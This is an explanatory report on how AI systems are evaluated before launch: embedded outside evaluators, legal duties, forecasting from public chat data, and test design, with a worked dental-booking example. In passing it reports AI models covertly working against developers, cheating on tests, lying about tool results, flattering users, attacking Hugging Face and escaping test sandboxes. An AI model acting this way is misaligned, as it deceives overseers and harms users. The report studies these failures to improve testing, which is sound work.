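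On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, leaders of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord's steps are voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

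The companies then had to agree on terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, dismissals like these could make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

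Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic would pay for the work directly. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess.

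On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received desks, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report, still needs approval to publish.

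OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or legally privileged material, and usually no details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI approves in advance which employees it can freely interview |
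| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

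A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers at least know that something is missing.

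Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a visit of only six weeks. The two organisations intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how test results affect release decisions, the question that matters most for readiness.

Critics say OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors,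 and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

The critics are right that assessors have less access than employees, and the conversations they miss could matter. Before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, some testers felt something was off but couldn't say what. That kind of unease is more likely to come up in a chat between colleagues than in a test result. An assessor who can talk only to approved people about an agreed topic could easily miss it.

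### What the law requires

European law requires testing but doesn't always require an outsider to do it. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by red teaming. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 also calls for independent outside evaluators. It makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as a comparable one already on the market, and for a developer that looks for a qualified evaluator but can't find one.

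Courts can also obtain information that developers don't volunteer. A deposition in a lawsuit revealed how Tesla had staged its self-driving film. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But lawsuits are usually filed after the launch, and often after the harm has occurred.

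### The conversations outsiders don't have

OpenAI's deployment simulation replays private customer conversations, so an outside tester usually can't repeat it. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether a public collection of chats could replace the private ones. Both work for OpenAI and helped develop the original method.

WildChat is a collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free use of the models, and the users agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll picked about 100,000 conversations at random and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply. A grader counted how often 19 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies, and the researchers compared these rates with those in real use of ChatGPT.

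Forecasts based on WildChat's public conversations were informative but clearly less accurate than those based on OpenAI's own data. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. If a misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an average error would give a forecast of about 4 or 24 with WildChat, and about 6 or 18 with the private data. Some errors were much larger. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

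Launch teams often want to know whether a new model is better or worse than the old one. Tests using WildChat's old conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. These tests could also reveal faults that didn't exist when people wrote the conversations, because the new model writes the replies. For example, GPT-5.1 used its search tool as a calculator about as often in the WildChat tests as it did in real use.

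WildChat was least useful for forecasting misbehaviour by agents. Six of the kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about a tool's results, were closely connected to using tools or working on longer tasks. The average forecasting error for these was about 37 times as large as for the others, though a few very bad forecasts may account for much of that average. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist only of a greeting. An outside tester would learn little from these conversations about how the ticket assistant handles a booking that takes ten steps.

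Outsiders also rarely see a model's raw reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the categories that normally rely on it rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning increased the error most, roughly tripling it, when the grader had to judge whether a model was concealing its uncertainty.

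Anyone can use public conversations, unlike private ones, to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Anthropic's testing tool Petri had also scored 11 of the models, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. The agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. The researchers don't know whether ordinary conversations reveal a model's tendency to misbehave seriously, or whether common faults, such as confident mistakes, largely determine the scores in both tests.

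They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so any bias that the company's models share would remain. A judge from another company would be a better test.

An outsider who uses WildChat still can't check the forecast afterwards. Sheahan and Carroll could measure the forecast's errors only because they had the real rates, and only for OpenAI's models. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may predict other companies' models less well. Developers could reduce this gap without releasing private conversations by collecting newer ones from volunteers, including sessions with agents, and publishing how well these predict the rates in real use.

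### Whether outside testing is worth having on these terms

Three researchers investigating the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents initially got two days on site and eventually six, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Apollo's stay at OpenAI should amount to roughly 500 working days, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face team. A short visit can still be useful for a narrow question, since three weeks were enough to find holes in Anthropic's monitoring, but it is a poor basis for declaring a whole system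 ready.

Outside evaluators' dependence on the developer's goodwill is harder to fix. METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and couldn't veto the public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that any participant could have left silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew after seeing its results. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main conclusions, and it admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its judgements.

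Refusing payment removes only part of this dependence. METR takes no money from developers for its evaluations, but several have given it free access to their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, and only three had no company involvement. All three covered models that anyone could download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Testing a closed model before release requires the developer's cooperation, and an evaluator who annoys the developer may be refused access to the next model.

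METR replies that a voluntary pilot can establish practices that later assessments make stricter. The terms did improve during 2026. In June, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, and in October, METR had the right to publish without a veto from Anthropic. But these were different companies, and either could change its terms. A legal duty to admit qualified evaluators would protect them much better than a good relationship with a developer does.

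Outside evaluators may also create security problems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A developer can reasonably limit what material leaves its premises, but the security risk is a better reason to provide secure computers on site than to hide evidence from the evaluator.

Another complaint is that these evaluators look mainly at severe risks. Most of the work described here concerns hacking, sabotage, weapons or loss of control, so a model could do well in all of it and still fail at everyday tasks such as booking the right train. The focus is reasonable because customers will notice a wrong ticket but can't tell whether a model would sabotage research. Reviewers can also test everyday quality with an ordinary account once a product is out. Other faults, such as flattery,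 are harmful but may please users, so neither specialists in severe risks nor satisfied customers are likely to look for them. A developer that hires outside testers should ask at least one of them to cover ordinary use.

Outside testers also have to justify their assumptions. A tester who invents 50 customer requests, for example, has to explain why real customers would ask for similar things, and may know less about this than the developer does. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that uncertainty grows as testers move from a model to a whole product to several agents working together.

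Outside testers and developers have equal reason to publish the assumptions behind their tests. If two teams with different assumptions reach the same verdict, it is less likely to depend on either team's choices. At a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised how companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

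### What surveys of disclosure measure

Most people who have to judge a system can't test it before launch, so they can only read what its developer has published. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 prominent agents. The researchers collected public information and wrote to the developers. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy. Evaluating the underlying model alone isn't enough, because the tools and permissions a developer adds can create new ways to fail.

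The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and use after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed the criteria and added new companies in 2025, so the fall doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive. Many of the criteria have little to do with readiness. A company can earn points for describing its training data even if it has never tested the product on realistic requests.

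In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, surveyed companies directly and let them answer that they had used outside testers but preferred not to name them. OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Readers can learn from this answer who tested a model, but not what the testers were unable to check or which findings OpenAI left out.

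These surveys measure what developers publish, which can be a poor guide to how well they test. Suppose one company publishes a report on 20 easy bookings by its ticket assistant, while another tests its assistant on 1,000 realistic bookings and keeps the results private. The first will look better in a survey, even though the second knows far more about its product. Outsiders still have no reason to trust the second company more, because they can't distinguish it from a company that tested nothing.

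## What a fair pre-launch evaluation should cover

Publishing more about an evaluation helps outsiders only if the evaluation was fair to the system, the audience, and the people the system affects. Testers should give the system a proper chance to show what it can do, with working tools, clear instructions and a correct answer key. Claims made to the audience should not go beyond the evidence. Testers should also look for failures as hard as they look for successes, to protect customers and anyone else the system affects.

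These aims can conflict. If the ticket assistant's developers spend a week refining the wording of every test request, the resulting score shows what the assistant can do at its best. Customers won't refine their requests, so reporting only that score would mislead an audience. The team can report it next to the score on ordinary requests and explain the difference. Giving a model a proper chance also protects the public, because testers who give it poor tools may wrongly conclude that it can't break into a computer.

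### What existing frameworks contribute

NASA grades the maturity of a technology by its readiness level. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2021) adapts the idea to machine learning, with ten levels from first principles (0) to deployment (9). A project has to pass a review to leave each level. The head of the research team is the only reviewer at level 0, but by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product.

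A team first demonstrates the technology in a real scenario at level 4. The decision to launch comes at level 8, after the team has turned the prototype into a product, connected it to existing systems and shown that it works in its final form. A convincing demonstration may therefore come when a project is only about halfway to launch. A system's level is the level of its least mature part. If the ticket assistant's language model is at level 8 and its connection to the payment service is at level 4, the assistant is at level 4.

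The journal version, *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (2022), supports the framework with examples from several organisations. These examples show that teams can use the framework, but they don't show how many failures it prevents.

*The ML Test Score*, by Breck, Cai and colleagues, describes a scoring system that Google had by 2017. It has 28 checks, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for a check it does by hand and a full point for one that runs automatically. Its final score is the lowest of its four section totals, so a team with 6, 6, 5 and 1 scores 1, which on this scale means there may be "serious holes in reliability". The scale matched people's impressions of Google's own systems, but a comparison with later failures would be stronger evidence. Most of the checks suit conventional systems, such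 as those that predict ad clicks, and don't cover an agent that can spend a customer's money.

Newer guidance covers language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft, divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. NIST accepts that benchmarks can't meet every objective of an evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), an international network, published its own practices for automated evaluations, but they leave out red teaming and the interpretation of results, and refer readers elsewhere for the added difficulties of testing agents. A launch team that followed both documents would still have much of its work to do. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, is closer to what such a team needs, because it starts from an organisation's own objectives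 and builds a set of tests around them.

None of this helps if the score doesn't support the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) borrows five kinds of validity from psychological testing. The table applies them, with examples, to the ticket assistant.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tests cover everything in the claim? | A test without return tickets can't support a claim about train tickets in general |
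| Criterion | Does the score predict an outcome that people already trust as a measure? | Versions with higher scores should lead to fewer refund requests |
| Construct | Does the test measure the quality in the claim? | An assistant that "understands travel" may only have memorised common routes |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Employees type at a desk, but customers type on a phone while running for a train |
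| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | A team rewarded for fast bookings may remove the step where customers confirm the price |

Content and external validity always need checking, but whether the other types do depends on the claim. The further a claim goes beyond what the team measured, the more evidence it needs. GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is fairly good evidence that a system can answer more questions of that kind, but poor evidence of general reasoning ability. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) turns the framework into three questions that any audience can ask: what the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

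### The claim and the product

A launch team should first write down its claim about the system, because the claim determines what to test. "The assistant books train tickets" is too vague. A better claim is that it books the journey the customer asked for on at least 95% of typed English requests for travel within Britain, and pays without the customer's confirmation on fewer than one in 1,000. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence.

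An AI system's success rate depends on what counts as a failure. Of 100 requests, a booking assistant might book 85 correctly, pass 10 to an employee and book 5 incorrectly. Its success rate is 85% if passing a request on counts as a failure, 95% if it counts as a success, and about 94% if only the 90 completed bookings are counted. Any of these can be reasonable, but the team should choose one before seeing the results, because afterward it will be tempted to pick the highest. The team should also report whether a person reviews the system's work, because a system that works alone has to be more accurate.

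The team then has to test the whole product, because parts that work separately can fail together. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part seems to have failed. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and testers could have caught such a mistake only by comparing its answers with the airline's own rules.

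The test version can also differ from the live one by accident. Google's teams often used separate code to prepare data for training and for live use. Breck and colleagues found that differences between the two caused problems for many teams, yet the check for them was among the least used. The ticket assistant would have this fault if the test timetable showed a date as "4 March" and the live one showed it as "03/04", which the assistant might read as 3 April.

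### Inputs, repeats and faults

The test requests should come from people outside the team. One of the Google teams relied heavily on its members' own use of the product, which couldn't protect users who were very different from them. Another team was sure its speech system couldn't be biased because it handled only sound waves. When the interviewers asked how well it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team realised it hadn't checked.

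An average can hide such a problem, so the team should also report results for each important group of users. Breck and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy rises by 1% worldwide but falls by 50% in one country.

Teams can test an evaluation by running it on a version of the system they have deliberately made worse. If the worse version of a ticket assistant scores as well as the real one, a good score isn't evidence of quality. Google's researchers recommend a related experiment that gives a small share of users a degraded model to find out whether offline scores predict what happens in real use. This would expose customers to the bad version, so a ticket company might prefer to use paid testers.

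Repeating requests shows whether the same ones keep failing. But each repeat uses a run that could have tested a new request, and new requests give a more precise estimate of the overall success rate. A team limited to 300 runs could use 200 for different requests and the other 100 to run 20 of those requests five more times each.

Some faults are so rare that the team has to cause them deliberately. If one payment in 500 times out, and the assistant then charges the customer twice in 30% of those cases, a double charge will happen about once in 1,700 bookings. In this example, 300 ordinary runs have only a 16% chance of revealing the fault, while 20 runs with a forced timeout have a 99.9% chance. Forced timeouts show what the assistant does when a payment times out, but the team needs records from the payment service to work out how often customers will be charged twice.

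Reliability engineers call this accelerated testing. Pan and colleagues describe three forms of it: running more tasks in less time, making the inputs harder, and making the surroundings worse. Long conversations need their own tests, because faults can build up over many turns. The team should include conversations as long as the longest it expects from customers, in which the tester changes their mind and switches subjects.

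### Serious failures, misuse and flattery

A success rate counts a misspelt name the same as a stolen card number. Multiplying the chance of each failure by its severity is better, but the resulting average can still hide the worst cases. An assistant that wastes £5 on each of 40 bookings in 1,000 has the same average cost as one that loses £200 on a single booking. For a customer who can't spare £200, the second is much worse. Researchers at Princeton University therefore want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. A launch team can go further by setting a separate limit for each class of failure, with the strictest for irreversible harm.

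How bad a failure is also depends on whether it can be caught and fixed. If the assistant books the wrong day but the customer immediately gets a summary with a cancel button, the customer may lose nothing. Pan and colleagues count recoverability as part of reliability and suggest measuring how long it takes to detect and repair a failure. For the ticket assistant, this means also testing the cancel button, the refund and the helpline.

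Misuse needs separate testing by people who try to make the system cause harm. For the ticket assistant, they might try to pay with someone else's saved card, ask where another customer is travelling, or hide an instruction in a station's web page. An ordinary sample of requests will contain few such attempts, and attackers who succeed will share the method.

Flattery also needs its own test, because customers may like it, as they did with the GPT-4o update. The team can put each question to the assistant twice, once neutrally and once with the customer's opinion added. For example, they can ask whether four minutes is long enough to change trains in Birmingham, then ask again in a new conversation and add "I'm sure it is." If the assistant gives a warning only in the first conversation, it has changed its advice to please the customer.

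### Objections and thresholds

Testers should be able to stop a launch, because managers can otherwise discount their findings. At Google, Breck and colleagues wanted an automated check to "bless" or "veto" each new model before it reached users. A person's objection is harder to handle, since it may be vague or wrong. One workable rule is to hold the launch until someone has investigated any written objection, and then let a person who doesn't manage the product decide. This delays the launch by a few days when the tester is wrong, but it gives testers time to turn a vague concern into a specific finding. The team can also record which objections turned out to be right, to learn how much weight to give later ones.

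The team should choose its thresholds before seeing any results, and base them on the consequences of failure. If a correct booking saves the company £3 of staff time and a wrong one costs £60 to put right, the assistant saves money only if it gets less than about 4.8% of bookings wrong. That figure doesn't include the harm to a customer who misses a train, so a fair threshold would be lower. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold doesn't match the consequences of being wrong.

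A new version of an existing product needs two thresholds. Breck and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model's error rate on an important group of cases should stay below 5% and should rise by less than one percentage point from one release to the next. The 5% limit catches a slow decline in quality, and the one-point limit catches a sudden drop.

### Disclosure and the check afterwards

When the team shows the system, it should disclose every edit, retry and piece of human help that could change what the audience concludes. One undisclosed retry per task can raise an apparent success rate from 80% to 96%. A single sentence is often enough: "This is the third of four attempts, we cut the waiting time, and an employee corrected the date." For use inside a company, Lavin and colleagues recommend a short card that accompanies the system and lists its data, assumptions and limits. A developer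 could publish a version of this card with the film of its demonstration.

After the demonstration or launch, the team should compare what happened with what it had predicted. This is the only way to find out whether its evaluations are any good. The comparison can take an hour after a demonstration on stage. After a launch, the team needs logs that link each failure to the version, tools and permissions in use at the time, and it must also count the successes.

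The team also needs to be able to restore an earlier version of the system. Breck and colleagues advise operators to practise this when there is no emergency, so that their first attempt isn't made under pressure. Lavin and colleagues send a deployed system back to level 7 or earlier whenever any component changes, so a new payment service would mean repeating the integration tests. The Princeton researchers would like AI developers to share what they learn from failures, as pilots do through an anonymous reporting system that has made flying much safer.

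### How test conditions change a verdict

Two careful teams can test the same model and reach opposite verdicts if they set up the test differently. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the material available to it as it works).

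Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models because the standard harness favors no developer. The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do with the right software around it. For a launch, the harness that matters is the one customers will get, so neither score would settle whether a product built on GPT-6 Astra is ready.

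Scoring rules can matter even more. METR estimated the length of task, measured in skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half of the time. The result was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. Counting a cheated task as a success makes the model look more capable, but counting it as a failure may hide an ability to solve the task honestly. NIST suggests checking the records of test runs for cheating and closing the loopholes that allow it. A launch team should also report the cheating separately. If the ticket assistant passes a test by marking an unpaid booking as paid, that is important evidence of how it might treat customers.

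Faulty tests can make a good system look bad. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have often used to compare models. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a system that solved every problem correctly could score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores. These errors may not cancel out, and a team can't correct for them without examining individual problems. Before blaming the system for a failure, the team should have a person check whether the answer was wrong.

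In 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside their tests, so a team has to isolate the test. Pan and colleagues recommend blocking network access by default, listing the targets an agent may contact, and keeping a switch that stops the agent.

### A worked example

A small company has built a voice agent that answers the phone for dental practices and books appointments. The company claims in writing that the agent makes the right booking on at least 90% of calls from adults who speak English. A call fails if the appointment has the wrong time, length or patient, if the caller hangs up without an appointment, or if the agent confirms a booking that isn't in the diary.

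The team plans 100 full rehearsals, each with a different request, over a real phone line and with a copy of a practice's diary. It decides beforehand to accept at most four failures. An agent that succeeds exactly 90% of the time would have only a 2.4% chance of passing this test.

Four calls fail, so the agent barely passes. The 95% interval for its failure rate runs from about 1% to 10%. The result supports the claim of a 90% success rate but not a claim of 95%, because an agent that succeeds exactly 95% of the time would do at least this well in 44% of such tests.

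The four failures aren't equally serious. Two callers gave up because the agent couldn't understand them. A third got half an hour for a treatment that takes an hour. The agent told the fourth that her appointment was booked, although the diary had rejected it. That last kind of failure could lead someone in pain to arrive at the dentist without an appointment. With one case in 100, its rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%.

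| Level of exposure | Do the rehearsals support it? | What the team should add |
|---|---|---|
| Edited video | Yes | A caption with the result, 96 successes in 100 rehearsals, and any edits |
| Rehearsed live show | Yes, for a few calls | A plan for a failure on stage |
| Live show with audience requests | Only if outsiders made up the test requests | About 100 unscripted calls from people outside the team |
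| Supervised hands-on use | Only with a copy of the diary and the same outside calls | An employee who can take over, and tests in a noisy hall |
| Limited preview | No | A repair for false confirmations, new tests, and a check on every booking |
| Open access | No | Evidence from the preview, and tests of misuse, faults and different groups of callers |

A rehearsed demonstration with three calls has about an 88% chance of going perfectly if the true failure rate is 4%, and a 73% chance if the rate is at the top of the interval. The company can reasonably accept this risk, since a failure on stage would embarrass it but wouldn't hurt a patient. The presenter could mention the four failures before dialling, which would make the demonstration more honest and a fifth failure less awkward.

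The team wrote the 100 requests itself, so the interval applies only to the kinds of call the team thought of. Audience members may make other kinds of request, such as booking for two children at once or asking for "the nice dentist, not the other one".

A limited preview puts real patients at risk, so the company first has to deal with the false confirmations. If it changes the software so that the agent reads each booking back from the diary before confirming it, the repaired agent is a new version. The company then needs 299 new calls without a false confirmation to claim that such errors happen on fewer than 1% of calls. During the preview, the company can also text each patient the booking as it appears in the diary and have the receptionist compare calls with the diary every evening. It would then usually find a false confirmation within a day.

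The company can test the agent on real calls before the preview. Lavin and colleagues recommend a period in shadow mode, in which a system works on live data but nobody acts on its output. With the callers' permission, the agent could listen while a receptionist takes the call, and propose a booking to compare with the receptionist's. This would test whether the agent understands real requests, but not how callers react to the agent's own questions, which they would first hear in the preview.

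For open access, the company would need much stronger evidence. If the agent takes 20,000 calls a day across the country, one false confirmation in 1,000 would send 20 people a day to appointments that don't exist. To claim a lower rate, the company needs about 3,000 calls without a false confirmation. Twenty practices taking 15 calls each per working day could handle that many in two weeks. The company should choose practices with different diary software, because a fault in the connection to one system could affect every call at one practice and none at another.

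A fair evaluation would also have to look at groups of callers separately. If 5% of callers have an accent that the speech recognition handles badly, and the agent fails on 40% of their calls and 2% of everyone else's, the overall failure rate is 3.9%, almost exactly what the rehearsals found. A hundred calls would include only about five from this group, too few to reveal the pattern. To claim 90% reliability for the group, the company would need at least 29 calls from its members, all without a failure.

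Other tests should cover situations that may not come up in the preview. Someone could pretend to be a patient's husband to find out when she will be at the dentist. A caller with a swollen face may insist that the problem can wait until next month, and the agent should pass the call to a person instead of agreeing. The diary may stop responding halfway through a booking, or a hundred people may call at once on a Monday morning. An outside tester should try at least the first two, because the company's own staff know what caller behavior the agent was designed to handle.

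The company also has to decide in advance what it will do if the 3,000 calls contain one false confirmation. It could plan to continue to 4,742 calls and accept one false confirmation in total, but it can't make that choice after seeing the result. Meanwhile, the receptionists keep doing their evening check, and every practice keeps a phone number that reaches a person.
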